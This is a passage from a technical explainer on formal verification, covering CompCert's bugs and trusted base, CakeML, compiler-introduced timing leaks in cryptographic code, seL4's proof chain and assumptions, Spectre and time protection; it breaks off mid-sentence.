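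Two other bugs came from the model of PowerPC assembly. CompCert generated an instruction with an offset of −44,432, but the instruction's 16-bit offset field cannot hold a value below −32,768. The model did not include this limit, so the proof could not rule out the error. The assembler, which turns assembly code into machine code, rejected the instruction.

By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, Csmith could find no wrong code from CompCert's development version. It found wrong code from every other compiler in the study. The result covers only the parts of C that Csmith generated, which then excluded floating-point numbers, unions, recursion and dynamic memory.

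Regehr, one of Csmith's developers, later ran a million random programs through CompCert 2.0 and another million through version 2.1, again without finding wrong code. For comparison, Regehr tested GCC and Clang, LLVM's C compiler, with their optimisations off, and GCC miscompiled one program and Clang none. An ordinary compiler that barely optimises may be nearly as reliable on such tests, but its output is slow. According to the CompCert manual, CompCert's code generally runs twice as fast as unoptimised GCC code and about 10% slower than code from GCC's first optimisation level.

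### What CompCert's users still trust

The manual estimates that the proofs cover about 90% of the compiler's algorithms, including all the optimisations. Monniaux and Boulmé examined the rest, along with the definitions and tools that the proofs depend on.

| Part | What users must trust | Faults found |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing and parsing | An external preprocessor, and unverified code that recognises type names and simplifies the program | An array of size 3 where the C standard requires 4, because the compiler used the wrong one of two variables with the same name |
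| Semantics of C | That the formal definition agrees with the standard | A value written to part of an uninitialised variable counted as undefined; no known wrong code |
| Extraction | Coq's translator to the language OCaml, and the OCaml compiler | None known to affect CompCert's output |
| Assembly output | Unverified code that expands some operations into several instructions and prints them | Operands in the wrong order, and faulty memory copying on four types of processor |
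| Assembling and linking | External tools, usually from GCC or LLVM | None described |

AbsInt, which sells CompCert, also sells Valex, a tool that compares the final binary with CompCert's assembly code for some processors. This reduces how much users must trust the items in the last row.

The assembly output was the weakest part. Besides the faults in the table, Monniaux and Boulmé describe errors in the lists of registers that some operations overwrite. CompCert happened not to keep lasting values in the omitted registers, so the errors apparently caused no wrong code. But a developer could have added an optimisation that used those registers, completed every proof, and released a compiler that generates wrong programs.

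Most of these faults came from long, tedious case distinctions that no one had tested systematically. Monniaux and Boulmé contrast this with academic research on verified compilers, which often focuses on removing axioms and the extractor from the trusted base, although neither has caused a known bug in CompCert. For a team with limited time, their evidence favours testing the instruction printer first.

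A different problem arises if a verified program and a verified compiler rely on different semantics for C. Gernot Heiser, the lead designer of the seL4 kernel, has argued that CompCert's definition of C might not match the one in seL4's proofs, and that translation validation of GCC's output is safer.

### A program that printed 2 instead of 0

Until version 2.7, CompCert's theorem covered only a complete program in a single file. Most C programs consist of many files, which programmers compile separately and then link. Kang and colleagues set out to extend the proof to such programs and found that CompCert 2.4 could get them wrong. Their example, slightly shortened here, has two files:

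```
/* first file */
#include <stdio.h>
int x;
extern int *const p;
int main(void) {
    x = 1;
    *p = 0;
    printf("%d\n", x + x);
}

/* second file */
extern int x;
int *const p = &x;
```

The word `extern` means that another file may define p, and `const` means that p never changes. The second file makes p point to x, so the assignment to `*p` sets x to 0 and the program should print 0. While compiling the first file, CompCert saw a constant without an initial value and concluded that it had none. A pointer without a value cannot point to x, so CompCert reasoned that the assignment leaves x alone:

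| Statement | Correct result | Result of CompCert's analysis |
|---|---|---|
| `x = 1` | x is 1 | x is 1 |
| `*p = 0` | x is 0 | x is still 1 |
| `x + x` | 0 | 2 |

CompCert therefore replaced the sum with the constant 2. The analysis is sound for a program in one file, because no other file can supply the value of p. The theorem was true, but it covered only such programs, and people usually compile several files separately and then link them.

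To prove separate compilation correct, Kang and colleagues had to show that analysing less of the program only makes the results more conservative. The proof failed for `extern` variables declared `const`, which exposed the bug. CompCert's developers fixed it by ignoring `const` on those variables. The extended proof took less than two person-months and added under 3% to the Coq code, because most of the original proof still applied.

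The work also uncovered a false axiom. CompCert converts some decimal numbers to integers by calling a helper function, and the axiom stated that the user's program does not define a function with that name, but nothing checked this. Kang and colleagues give a program that defines its own version of the helper and prints 3 where the correct answer is 5. They acknowledge that C reserves such names, so the program's behaviour is undefined and the C standard allows it to print 3. The axiom was still false, and the developers replaced it with a check that they proved correct in Coq.

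### Compiling the compiler inside the logic

The CompCert that people run is itself a binary. Coq's extractor translates the proved functions into OCaml, and the unverified OCaml compiler compiles that code to the binary. CakeML, a verified compiler for a functional language of the same name, avoids both steps.

They wrote the compiler as a mathematical function, compile, in the proof assistant HOL4, and proved that for every program p the machine code compile(p) behaves as p allows. They also produced a CakeML program P and a proof that P computes this same function. HOL4 then evaluated compile(P) by logical inference, with its kernel checking every step. The outcome was a theorem of the form

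compile(P) = M,

where M is a particular sequence of machine instructions. By the compiler's correctness theorem, M behaves as P allows, and P computes compile. M is therefore a working compiler whose own machine code has a proof, and anyone can run it outside HOL4.

This removes the extractor and the OCaml compiler from the trusted base of the finished compiler. CakeML also generates machine code directly, so it doesn't rely on a separate assembler to choose the right instructions. Its users still trust HOL4's kernel, the semantics of the CakeML language, the model of the processor (which a later project linked to a verified processor), and a small amount of unverified input and output code. The theorem allows a compiled program to stop early if it runs out of memory.

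Monniaux and Boulmé doubt that generating machine code directly from a proof assistant is always safer than going through OCaml. Far more people have tested OCaml's code generator than one built for a few verification projects, and instructions and calls to outside code are hard to model correctly. They report that CakeML had a problem with oversized numbers in instructions for MIPS processors, similar to one CompCert had on PowerPC. Self-compilation does not help with such errors, because the theorem is stated in terms of the processor model.

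### When the results are right but the timing leaks

CompCert's theorem does not cover running time, and ordinary compilers are not guaranteed to preserve it either. This matters in cryptography because an attacker who measures how long a computation takes can sometimes work out a secret key. Cryptographers therefore write "constant-time" code, in which no branch and no memory address depends on a secret.

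The reference code for ML-KEM, which was originally called Kyber, shows how a compiler can undo this. One routine turns each bit b of a secret message into the number 0 or 1,665. The obvious code would test b and branch. The reference code instead computes

(−b) AND 1665,

where AND combines the two numbers bit by bit. If b is 1, then −b consists entirely of ones and the result is 1,665. If b is 0, the result is 0. The source uses the same operations in both cases. But a compiler can recognise that this formula is equivalent to "if b is 1 then 1,665, otherwise 0" and generate a branch after all. The results are identical, so refinement holds.

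In *Compiler-introduced timing leak in Kyber reference implementation*, Purnal (2024) reported that Clang versions 15 to 18 could introduce such a leak, and recovered a complete ML-KEM-512 key in under ten minutes on a laptop. The US vulnerability database entry, NVD's *CVE-2024-36405*, describes the attack as local and based on the total time taken to decrypt a shared key. PQShield found the branch responsible for the leak at several optimisation settings, including the one for small programs. At the higher settings, it appeared only when Clang was told not to process several numbers at once. The database entry warns against relying on compiler settings as a defence.

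To find out how common such leaks are, Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Bad*, compiled eight cryptographic libraries with many versions of GCC and LLVM for six types of processor. They ran each binary with different secret keys, holding everything else fixed, and compared the instructions it executed and the memory addresses it used. After filtering out leaks already present in the source, they found secret-dependent branches in 429 of 5,716 binaries (7.5%) and secret-dependent memory addresses in 368 (6.4%). Such dependences are not always exploitable, but the tests may also have missed leaks, because each used only eight runs.

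HACL* was among the affected libraries, although its developers had proved that the source code had no such leaks. Its code for a common elliptic curve uses the same kind of bit arithmetic as ML-KEM to choose between two values. LLVM versions 13 to 15 compiled this arithmetic into a branch for RISC-V and 32-bit Intel processors at every optimisation level except the lowest. Schneider and colleagues traced the change to an LLVM pass that simplifies arithmetic. The pass replaces the bit arithmetic with a general "select" operation, which a later stage may implement as a branch.

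A compiler can preserve constant-time behaviour if its semantics records what an attacker might observe. Let leak(X, p, s) be the sequence of branches and memory addresses when program X runs with public input p and secret s. The source S is constant-time if

leak(S, p, s₁) = leak(S, p, s₂)

for every p and every pair of secrets s₁ and s₂. The compiler preserves the property if the same equation then holds for the compiled program. Barthe, Blazy and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of a Constant-Time Preserving C Compiler*, added such records to CompCert's intermediate languages and proved that a modified version of the compiler preserves the property. They reused much of the original correctness proof. The survey *Formalization of security* (2026) reports a similar proof for Jasmin, a language and compiler for cryptography, and notes that existing verified compilers needed surprisingly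 little change.

These proofs do not cover speculative execution, in which a processor predicts the outcome of a branch and continues executing before checking the prediction. *Preservation of Speculative Constant-Time by Compilation* (Arranz Olmos, Barthe and colleagues, 2025) proves that a small compiler built from some of Jasmin's most important passes preserves a stronger property that covers speculative execution.

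Preservation helps only if the source is already constant-time. In *FreeSBee*, Ganz, Knothe and colleagues (2026) extended CompCert to remove secret-dependent branches left in the source. The programmer marks the secret variables, an analysis finds everything that depends on them, and the compiler generates code that computes both sides of each affected branch and keeps the correct result. The team has proved part of this transformation correct.

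The team tested the new compiler on an electronic door opener whose decryption code calls a multiplication routine 144 times per block. The routine takes a shortcut when a secret factor is zero, which happens in about one call in 256, so about 43% of decryptions take it at least once. The compiler removed the shortcut, and the standard deviation of the decryption time fell from 78.8 to 19.3 processor cycles. In the simplest timing model, decryption had taken between 64,100 and 105,600 cycles and now always took 200,100, roughly double the previous worst case. Decryption time still varied in models with a data cache or variable-speed multiplication. The team removed the remaining cache effects by changing the source so that each table lookup accesses the whole table.

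Few people run binaries from compilers like these. Schneider and colleagues point out that these compilers support few processor types and may require expert annotations, and that Linux distributions build their cryptographic libraries with GCC and LLVM.

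## seL4: one proof chain from specification to binary

seL4's developers compile the kernel with GCC and, for some versions, prove that the resulting binary does what the C source does. This technique, called translation validation, checks one compiled program and does not prove the compiler correct.

A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, so it provides only basic mechanisms such as threads, virtual memory and messages between programs, while most device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. A program can use an object, such as a page of memory, only if it holds a capability, which is a kernel-managed token that grants particular rights to that object. The verified kernel runs on a single processor core and checks for interrupts only at a few chosen points. Its developers could therefore treat it as a sequential program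 and avoid the kind of interleaving that caused Remote Agent's deadlock.

### From security properties to C code

At the top of the chain are three security properties, which the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* defines for programs running on the kernel. A program cannot modify data without authorisation (integrity), interfere with other programs' access to resources (availability), or learn other programs' information without authorisation (confidentiality). The abstract specification, which describes how the kernel behaves, has these properties if the system is set up correctly. Below it is an executable specification with more detail. According to Trustworthy Systems' *The L4.verified project*, an account by the group that created seL4, this specification comes automatically from a prototype in the language Haskell. The C code and the binary follow:

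beh(binary) ⊆ beh(C code) ⊆ beh(executable specification) ⊆ beh(abstract specification).

Refinement proofs connect the executable specification to both the abstract specification and the C code, so nobody has to trust the Haskell prototype from which it was translated. Refinement alone does not preserve confidentiality, which holds at the lower levels only if the abstract specification leaves open no choice whose outcome could reveal a secret.

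The developers completed the proof from the abstract specification to C on 29 July 2009, when they removed the last "sorry", which marks a statement accepted without proof in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. Lin (2026), in *Paper Notes*, summarises the figures published in 2009 as 8,700 lines of C, 600 lines of assembly, about 200,000 lines of proof and about 11 person-years of work specific to seL4. That is roughly 23 lines of proof for each line of C.

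### Checking GCC's output

Sewell, Myreen and Klein extended the chain to the binary in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (2013), using a newer version of seL4 with about 9,500 lines of C. They had tried CompCert and found the result unsatisfactory. CompCert's theorem applies only if the source never executes an undefined operation, and kernels break the C standard on purpose. seL4, for example, allocates memory through its own mechanism instead of C's `malloc`. CompCert's C semantics is also written in Coq and seL4's in Isabelle/HOL. The two logics are not directly compatible, so proving that the two semantics agree would be hard.

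Heiser (2026) traces the risk of such a mismatch to ambiguities in the semantics of C. Speed was another reason to avoid CompCert. In 2015, Heiser wrote in the mailing-list thread *Joint a formally verified C compiler with seL4?* that CompCert made the kernel significantly slower.

Translation validation avoids the problem of two semantics because Sewell and colleagues compare the binary with the same formal model of the C code that the higher-level proofs use. Neither that model nor GCC has to follow the C standard, as long as they agree on the seL4 code.

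The comparison begins by turning the machine code into logic. One of their examples is a C function that averages two unsigned integers:

```
uint avg(uint i, uint j) {
    return (i + j) / 2;
}
```

GCC compiles this into three ARM instructions, which add two registers, shift the sum right by one place and return. A tool called a decompiler extracts the function

avg(r0, r1) = (r1 + r0) >>> 1,

where + wraps round at 2³² and >>> 1 is the shift. It also proves in HOL4 that these instructions have this effect on a formal model of ARM processors. Given 3,000,000,000 and 2,000,000,000, the function returns 352,516,352 instead of 2,500,000,000, much like Bloch's binary search. The C version returns the same wrong answer, so the comparison would succeed. Translation validation only shows that the binary does what the C code does, and the proofs further up must show that this is what anyone wanted.

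Next, the tools convert both versions into graphs with three kinds of node: one updates a variable, one chooses a branch and one calls a function. The C graph also has an error exit for each operation that C forbids, such as reading through a null pointer. The higher proofs have already shown that seL4 never takes these exits, so the comparison may assume it. For each pair of functions, an automatic solver looks for values that satisfy

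inputs match, and C avoids the error exits, and (results differ or the binary reaches an error).

If no such values exist, the binary function refines the C function. The tool assumes that each called function gives matching results for matching inputs, and checks that function separately.

Loops need more work. If a loop runs only a few times, the tool unrolls it much as CBMC does. For other loops, it uses induction. Suppose the C code visits a[i] for successive values of i, while GCC's code keeps an address r and adds 4 to it on each pass. The tool looks for a point in each loop where the two programs are in step, and for a relation that always holds there, in this case

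r = a + 4i,

where a is the address of the array. The solver proves the relation for the first passes, then proves that it continues to hold. The tool finds such relations by trial and error. In 33 of seL4's 43 loops, the first candidate that passed an early check was correct, but one loop took 84 attempts.

Sewell and colleagues ran the comparison on the output of GCC 4.5.1 at two optimisation levels:

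| | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the binary | 11,736 | 12,299 |
| Pairs of functions | 260 | 225 |
| Proved | 234 | 145 |
| Failed | 0 | 18 |
| Abandoned | 26 | 62 |
| Time for the proofs | 59 minutes | 4 hours 23 minutes |

Of the 26 abandoned pairs at level 1, 21 were functions that access the hardware directly, which the C proof had also left out. Three were start-up functions with nested loops, and two were part of an optional shortcut and had hardware operations copied into them. seL4 normally uses level 2, and choosing level 1 slows system calls by 15–20%.

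In *Translation Validation for Verified, Efficient and Timely Operating Systems*, Sewell (2017) reduced the failures at level 2 to three out of 258 pairs, although the run took more than four days. The reduction required small changes to seL4's source, such as removing unused padding from data structures and preventing GCC from merging certain functions.

These checks remove GCC, the linker and the tool that reads the C source from the trusted base, but they add other tools to it. In 2013 the team ran the solver Z3 for up to two seconds on each question, then SONOLAR if Z3 failed. Sewell's later runs used SONOLAR, CVC4 and Yices2. The seL4 Foundation acknowledges that Z3 and SONOLAR give less assurance than Isabelle/HOL and HOL4. The 2013 tools also converted the decompiled functions into graphs without proving the conversion correct. Although the refinement proofs fit together logically,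 no single proof assistant contains the whole theorem from specification to binary.

### Errors that the comparison exposed

Sewell and colleagues found no compiler bugs in 2013. Sewell's later work, however, exposed missing conditions in the C proof.

When a C program reads p[42], seL4's semantics required a proof only that this element's address was valid. The C standard also lets a compiler assume that p[0], p[42] and everything between them belong to one array. In code that copies messages, a pointer had an offset too large to fit inside a certain buffer. GCC could therefore infer that the pointer and the buffer referred to separate memory and reorder accesses to them, although the seL4 proof did not justify that inference.

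When Sewell added the missing condition, it turned out to be false as first stated. The proof records the type of data in each part of memory, and for some new arrays it listed the elements but not the array. The repair took seven weeks, adding nearly 4,000 lines to the proof between the executable specification and C and removing about 2,600. Sewell called the defects minor and reported no misbehaviour in the kernel. Still, until then the theorem about the C code had relied on a semantics with weaker requirements for programs than GCC's.

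A simpler error was in the unverified start-up code, which shifted the number 15 left by 28 places. The result, 4,026,531,840, is too large for a signed 32-bit integer, so the operation is undefined and the C version always takes an error exit. The comparison assumes that the C version never takes this exit, so the solver would have accepted any binary for this function. The tool caught the problem by testing whether its assumptions can all be true together. Making the constant unsigned fixed it.

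### What the proofs assume

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what can still go wrong in a kernel with the full set of proofs. The table adds an example of a failure for each item:

| Assumption | Possible failure | What developers do instead of proving it |
|---|---|---|
| About 340 lines of ARM assembly are correct | When the kernel switches between programs, one program receives another's data | Review the code by hand |
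| About 1,200 lines of start-up code put the kernel in a correct initial state | The kernel starts in a state that the proof does not cover | Review the code; they also proved an earlier version against an executable specification |
| The kernel manages caches and address translation correctly | The processor uses an outdated translation and lets a program reach memory it no longer owns | Review and test this code |
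| Only the processor and its memory-management unit access memory directly | A network card overwrites the kernel | Leave such devices out, or verify their drivers |
| The hardware matches the formal model | A faulty chip or a cosmic ray changes a value | Compare the model with real chips, and run them within their operating limits |
| The model includes every channel through which information can flow | One program learns another's secret by measuring time | Limit the confidentiality claim to channels in the model |

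The developers know the last assumption is false. The confidentiality proof covers the places where the kernel stores data, but not timing. Integrity does not depend on this assumption, and neither does functional correctness, the property that the C code does only what the specification allows.

An unverified driver can program a device that accesses memory directly to overwrite the kernel. Many machines have a unit that restricts which memory a device can reach, but none of the verified configurations accounts for it, so anyone who uses it to contain an untrusted driver is relying on unproved code.

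The kernel controls how virtual addresses map to physical memory, so a mistake in the mapping could change what the kernel itself reads and writes. The developers modelled memory as behaving normally while the kernel runs, and proved conditions that they believe guarantee this. Isabelle/HOL checked those proofs, but people had to judge that the conditions were sufficient.

The seL4 Foundation argues that a short list of assumptions is easier to examine than thousands of lines of code. This is true of the assumptions about the assembly and start-up code, but the hardware assumption, though also short, covers an entire processor.

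### Which versions have which proofs

seL4's build options select the processor and the kernel's features. A proof applies only to particular combinations of options, which the developers call verified configurations. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with two later announcements by Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the seL4 verification work.

| Configuration | Specification to C | Integrity and confidentiality | C to binary |
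|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit ARM, Sabre Lite board | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit ARM, i.MX8MM board or with virtualisation | Yes | No | No |
| 64-bit ARM with virtualisation | Yes | Yes, since August 2026 | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes, except an optional shortcut for common calls | Yes | Not on the Foundation's list |
| 64-bit RISC-V with real-time extensions | Yes, since June 2026 | No | No |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes, except the shortcut | No | No |

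Heiser (2021), in *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*, announced that the proof had reached the binary on RISC-V, but the Foundation lists binary correctness only for the Sabre Lite configuration. A buyer who needs that proof on RISC-V should ask which kernel version and build settings it covers.

The real-time extensions let critical and less critical tasks share a processor, and Proofcraft is adapting the proof of these extensions to 64-bit ARM. Most modern processors have several cores, but no verified configuration runs one kernel across them. Proofcraft is also extending the proofs to a design that runs a separate copy of seL4 on each core.

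### Bugs since 2009

The seL4 Foundation reports no functional correctness defects in verified code since 2009, and no integrity defects since the developers finished the integrity proof. This is the developers' own count, but the code and proofs have been public since 2014, so outsiders can look for counterexamples. The count covers only departures from the specification in about 10,000 lines of proved code. The Foundation also acknowledges small defects in every class of unproved code in verified configurations, including start-up code and assumptions about hardware and compilers.

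Unverified configurations of seL4 share many of the verified kernel's developers and much of its design, so the two can usefully be compared. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) describes a crash in a multicore configuration with virtualisation, caused by reading through a null pointer, which is a kind of error that a functional correctness proof rules out. The Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) describes another crash, in x86 virtualisation code that had been wrong since version 4.0.0. The comparison favours verification, but virtualisation and multicore support are also difficult to implement, so some of the difference may be due to harder code rather than missing proofs.

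Version 16.0.0, released in July 2026, fixed a worse fault in the x86 virtualisation code, one that let an attacker run code with the kernel's full privileges. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) also describes two faults that affected verified configurations.

One bug could crash the kernel on 32-bit ARM. A program with enough authority could map a page of memory, map a page table and then unmap the table, which left the program with an outdated capability for a page that was no longer mapped. If the program then asked the kernel to clean the cache for that page, the kernel did not check whether the page was still mapped, and the processor raised a fault that stopped the whole system. The proof assumes that cache operations have no effect on the kernel's behaviour, which is true only if the kernel uses them correctly. The bug was in every version before the fix. The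 Foundation rated it critical, but noted that two common frameworks for building seL4 systems do not give their components the capabilities needed to trigger it.

The other fault occurred when the kernel switched between programs on ARM processors with virtualisation. The kernel did not save and restore one register, so a program running as a guest operating system could overwrite the value that another was about to read. This breaks integrity, but the proof did not rule out the fault because it assumes that switching works.

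Both faults arose where the proof relied on an assumption, so they do not contradict the count of zero. They do show that a user of a verified configuration can still suffer a crash or lose isolation. Proof work also exposed bugs before it was complete. The Foundation credits the proofs for the real-time extensions with finding several of the problems fixed in version 16.0.0.

For version 17.0.0, released later in 2026, the developers audited code that is part of verified configurations but not covered by the proofs. The Foundation thanked the AI company Anthropic in its *seL4 News* announcement for reporting several of the issues.

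### From a verified kernel to a verified system

Someone who downloads seL4 does not necessarily get a verified kernel. *The Next 700 Verified seL4 Platforms* (Klein, 2025) lists 29 platforms on which seL4 runs. A year earlier, only one of the five RISC-V platforms on the list had been verified. The user must choose a verified configuration and, for the binary proof to apply where one exists, compile with the settings it supports.

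Even then, the rest of the system may be insecure. In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, Andronick warned seL4's users that isolation also depends on how they design and initialise their system. Suppose a medical device runs a pump controller and an unverified network program. If the designer gives the network program a capability to write to the controller's memory, seL4 will correctly allow the writes, because it enforces the policy it receives. The integrity theorem does not apply to programs that have write access to each other.

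Designers can describe which components hold which capabilities in the capDL language, and a program sets up the system from that description. The developers have proved this program correct for the Sabre Lite configuration and have started the corresponding proof for 64-bit ARM.

Confidentiality holds only between groups of programs called domains, each of which must get fixed periods of processor time. Until June 2026, developers had to build one permanent timetable into the kernel. This made the proof hard to use, because a virtual machine may need longer periods during startup than afterwards. Proofcraft has since added and verified a way to load different timetables while the system runs.

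The pump controller needs its own proof. In the mailing-list thread *camkes and compcert*, a user asked whether seL4's binary verification also covered the C code in users' own components. The answer was that it could in principle, but nobody was running it on such code because the tools work best when the C code already has a proof. seL4 can stop a faulty network program from altering the controller's memory, but without a proof of the controller's code, the controller could still calculate the wrong dose.

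## From binary to hardware

seL4's binary proof rests on a formal model of an ARM processor's instruction set, and proofs about other binaries rest on similar models. An instruction-set model describes what each instruction does to the registers and memory. It usually leaves out how long an instruction takes, along with the caches and predictions that make processors fast. It also assumes that the chip never makes a mistake. Manufacturers keep the omitted details out of the official description on purpose, so that one binary runs on many chips and they can change the design.

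### Checking the model against the chip

Anthony Fox and Magnus Myreen wrote the ARM model used in seL4's binary proof. They tested it by running instructions on ARM development boards and comparing the results with the model's predictions. Like Cedar's differential tests, this covers only the inputs and chips they tested.

Proofs can also expose errors in a model. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes a proof of xv6, a small teaching kernel, on the official RISC-V model. The theorem is about the bytes of the kernel binary, so it does not depend on GCC being correct. AI agents wrote much of the proof, which took 102 days and has 1.6 million lines for 6,657 lines of source code.

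The error concerned page tables, which record the memory each program may use. A processor marks a page's entry in the table when a program reads or writes the page. In the model, a core wrote the marked entry back without checking that it was still valid. If another core had just cleared the entry to free the page, this write restored the old entry, and the program regained access to memory it no longer owned. Kaashoek and Zeldovich could not finish their proof while the model allowed this. The model's developers agreed that it was an error.

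The proof exposed this error because the model allowed too many behaviours. But a behaviour missing from the model, like a requirement missing from a specification, makes proofs easier. For example, the xv6 theorem assumes that each core's writes reach memory in the order the core issued them, so it does not cover chips that reorder writes, which the RISC-V standard permits.

An early version of the crash-safety theorem had a similar fault. It assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every reboot, so it proved nothing about files after a power failure. An AI agent had recorded this in a long design document that Kaashoek and Zeldovich had not read in full. The final theorem covers files that persist across reboots, but it does not rule out one process learning another's data.

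### Spectre

Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018), in *Spectre Attacks*, showed how much an instruction-set model can miss. Consider this code, in which `a` has 16 elements:

```
if (x < size) {
    y = b[a[x] * 256];
}
```

The check ensures that the program never reads outside `a`. Suppose an attacker supplies x = 1000, and the byte at that position is part of a secret key and has the value 83.

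| Step | In the instruction-set model | On the processor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1000 < 16 is false | `size` is in slow main memory, so the comparison must wait, perhaps for hundreds of cycles |
| 2 | The program skips the body | Earlier values of x passed the check, so the processor predicts that this one will too and starts on the body |
| 3 | | It reads 83 from outside `a`, then reads `b[21248]`, which copies that part of `b` into the cache |
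| 4 | | `size` arrives, the prediction proves wrong, and the processor restores its registers |
| 5 | y is unchanged | y is unchanged, but part of `b` is still in the cache |

A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. An attacker who can time reads will see that one part of `b` loads faster than the rest, and its position reveals the 83. The factor of 256 maps each possible byte value to a separate cache line, the block of 64 or 128 bytes that a cache loads at once.

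Kocher and colleagues confirmed the problem on processors from Intel and AMD and on ARM-based chips from Samsung and Qualcomm. One test program read the whole memory of another program. A second, written in JavaScript, read data from the browser process running it. They wrote that a sound solution would require changes to processor designs and instruction sets, so that programmers know what a processor may leak.

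### Why correctness survives and secrecy does not

Functional correctness is a claim about the results of each run. After a wrong prediction, the processor restores its registers, so the results match the model's and a proof that the program computes the right value of y still holds.

Confidentiality compares runs. As Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023), in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, explain, one takes two runs that start in the same state except for a secret, and asks whether an observer without access to the secret could tell them apart. Write obs(s) for what the observer sees when the secret is s. Secrecy then requires

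obs(83) = obs(84).

This holds for the example if the observer sees only their own registers and memory. If they can also detect what is in the cache, the two sides differ, because the first run loads `b[21248]` and the second loads `b[21504]`. The same kind of omission can affect constant-time cryptographic code. On the ARM Cortex-M3, for instance, multiplication time depends on the operands, so code with no secret-dependent branches or addresses can still leak secrets.

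Adding a cache to the model is not enough, because ordinary refinement does not always preserve secrecy. The program that always printed the first bit of a password refined its specification and still leaked that bit. seL4's confidentiality proofs avoid this problem by making everything observable in the specification deterministic, so that the specification allows exactly one observation for each secret. Any observation the implementation produces must be that one, so it reveals nothing more than the specification does. This does not work for timing, because the sequence of memory accesses depends on the compiler, on how the processor reorders instructions and on which data the cache discards, and manufacturers rarely publish these details.

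### Time protection

*Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) acknowledged that seL4's verification does not model time and so cannot support any claim about timing channels. The researchers responded with time protection, in which the operating system stops programs in different security domains from affecting each other's speed through shared hardware. *Time Protection* (Ge, Chothia and colleagues, 2018) describes an implementation in an experimental version of seL4.

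For large caches, the kernel uses page colouring. A page's physical address determines which part of the cache can hold it, and pages that compete for the same part have the same "colour". A cache of size S that can hold w lines at each position has

S / (w × page size)

colours. The ARM board's second-level cache holds 1 MiB with w = 16, so with pages of 4 KiB it has 16 colours. The kernel gives each domain different colours, and the domains cannot displace each other's data. The x86 chip's first-level data cache holds 32 KiB with w = 8, which gives one colour and nothing to divide. The kernel must empty such caches whenever it switches domains. Emptying takes longer if the last program changed a lot of data, so the kernel also waits until a fixed time has passed. Each domain gets its own copy of the kernel too, because system calls leave traces in the cache.

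Ge and colleagues measured how much information a malicious program could send to another through each channel. Because random noise looks like a small leak, they also shuffled the data to find the largest value consistent with no leak. The figures are in thousandths of a bit per symbol sent:

| Channel | Unprotected | With time protection | Largest value consistent with no leak |
|---|---|---|---|
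| x86, first-level data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| x86, address-translation cache | 2,300 | 16.8 | 23.9 |
| x86, second-level cache | 2,700 | 50.5 | 3.7 |
| ARM, first-level data cache | 2,000 | 30.2 | 39.7 |
| ARM, second-level cache | 1,900 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| ARM, pause while another domain runs | 1,400 | 210 | 237.2 |

The x86 second-level cache still leaked. Ge and colleagues suspected the prefetcher, a circuit that loads data before a program uses it. Switching the prefetcher off reduced the leak to 6.4, still above the 4.1 that could arise by chance. The last row is weak evidence of protection, since the test could have missed a leak of a fifth of a bit. Ge and colleagues point out that sampled data can never prove that there is no leak.

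The overhead was modest. Switching domains took about 30 microseconds on both machines, compared with under 2 microseconds without protection and 271 to 414 for emptying every cache. With a switch every 10 milliseconds, that is 0.3% of the time. Benchmarks that shared a core with an attacking program ran between 5.5% slower and 5.8% faster. Some sped up because colouring also stopped the attacker from displacing their cached data. Sending a message between programs became 13–15% slower on ARM and hardly changed on x86.

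Time protection limits leaks between security domains, so it does not protect a user's passwords from untrusted JavaScript that the browser runs in the same process.

*Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) reports that the x86 and ARM chips tested had no instruction for clearing much of the state inside a core, so some channels cannot be closed. Researchers added such an instruction, called fence.t, to an open-source RISC-V processor. It clears this state and waits for a set time, and adding it required 0.4% more silicon. In *fence.t.s*, Wistoff, Heiser and Benini (2024) adapted the idea to a more complex core that executes instructions out of order, where it reduced performance by 1.0%.

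### How far the time-protection proof has got

Buckley and colleagues found a way to reason about timing without knowing the exact sequence of memory accesses. Their specification records a set of touched addresses, TA, containing every address that the kernel might access on behalf of a domain. They then consider all possible sequences of accesses within this set. If TA stays inside the domain's own part of memory, none of those sequences can affect another domain's part of the cache. The set may be too large without harm, as long as

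addresses actually accessed ⊆ TA ⊆ the domain's part of memory.

This is a claim about single runs, so refinement can preserve it.

In 2023 Buckley and colleagues proved that a kernel model that is secure and tracks touched addresses enforces time protection if the hardware meets a list of requirements. For instance, the time needed to clear the state inside a core must depend only on that state. The work also exposed a flaw in the earlier design by Ge and colleagues, which loaded shared kernel data into the cache at every switch to put the cache in a known state. Buckley and colleagues concluded that ordinary reads cannot guarantee this unless one knows how the cache chooses what to discard.

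Nobody has yet proved that seL4 meets the theorem's conditions. In *Where are we with Time Protection?*, Sison (2026) told seL4's users in September that the original plan had broken too many existing proofs, with more than 685 breakages still to repair. Many of those proofs assume that reading memory leaves the model's state unchanged, but tracking touched addresses changes that state at every read. The new plan is to fix the set of addresses in advance and prove that the kernel's references never point outside it. That proof was still in progress for the abstract specification. For the step down to C, *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection* (Liang, 2025) demonstrated a method on a small part of the kernel.

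The planned theorem covers one core and domains that never communicate. Allowing messages in one direction only is difficult because a receiver can push the sender's data out of the cache just by reading shared memory, and the sender can detect this. Copying each message between separate buffers closes this channel but adds 19–34% overhead per page, according to Sison.

### Proofs that reach the processor's design

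Some projects have proved that a processor's design follows its instruction set, rather than assuming that the processor does. In *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor*, Lööw, Kumar and colleagues (2019) connected the CakeML compiler to Silver, a simple processor they designed and verified. They described the circuit in Verilog, a standard hardware language, and proved that for any number of instructions k, the circuit's state after some number of clock cycles matches the state of the instruction-set model after k instructions.

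One of their examples is a program that counts words. The combined theorem has this form:

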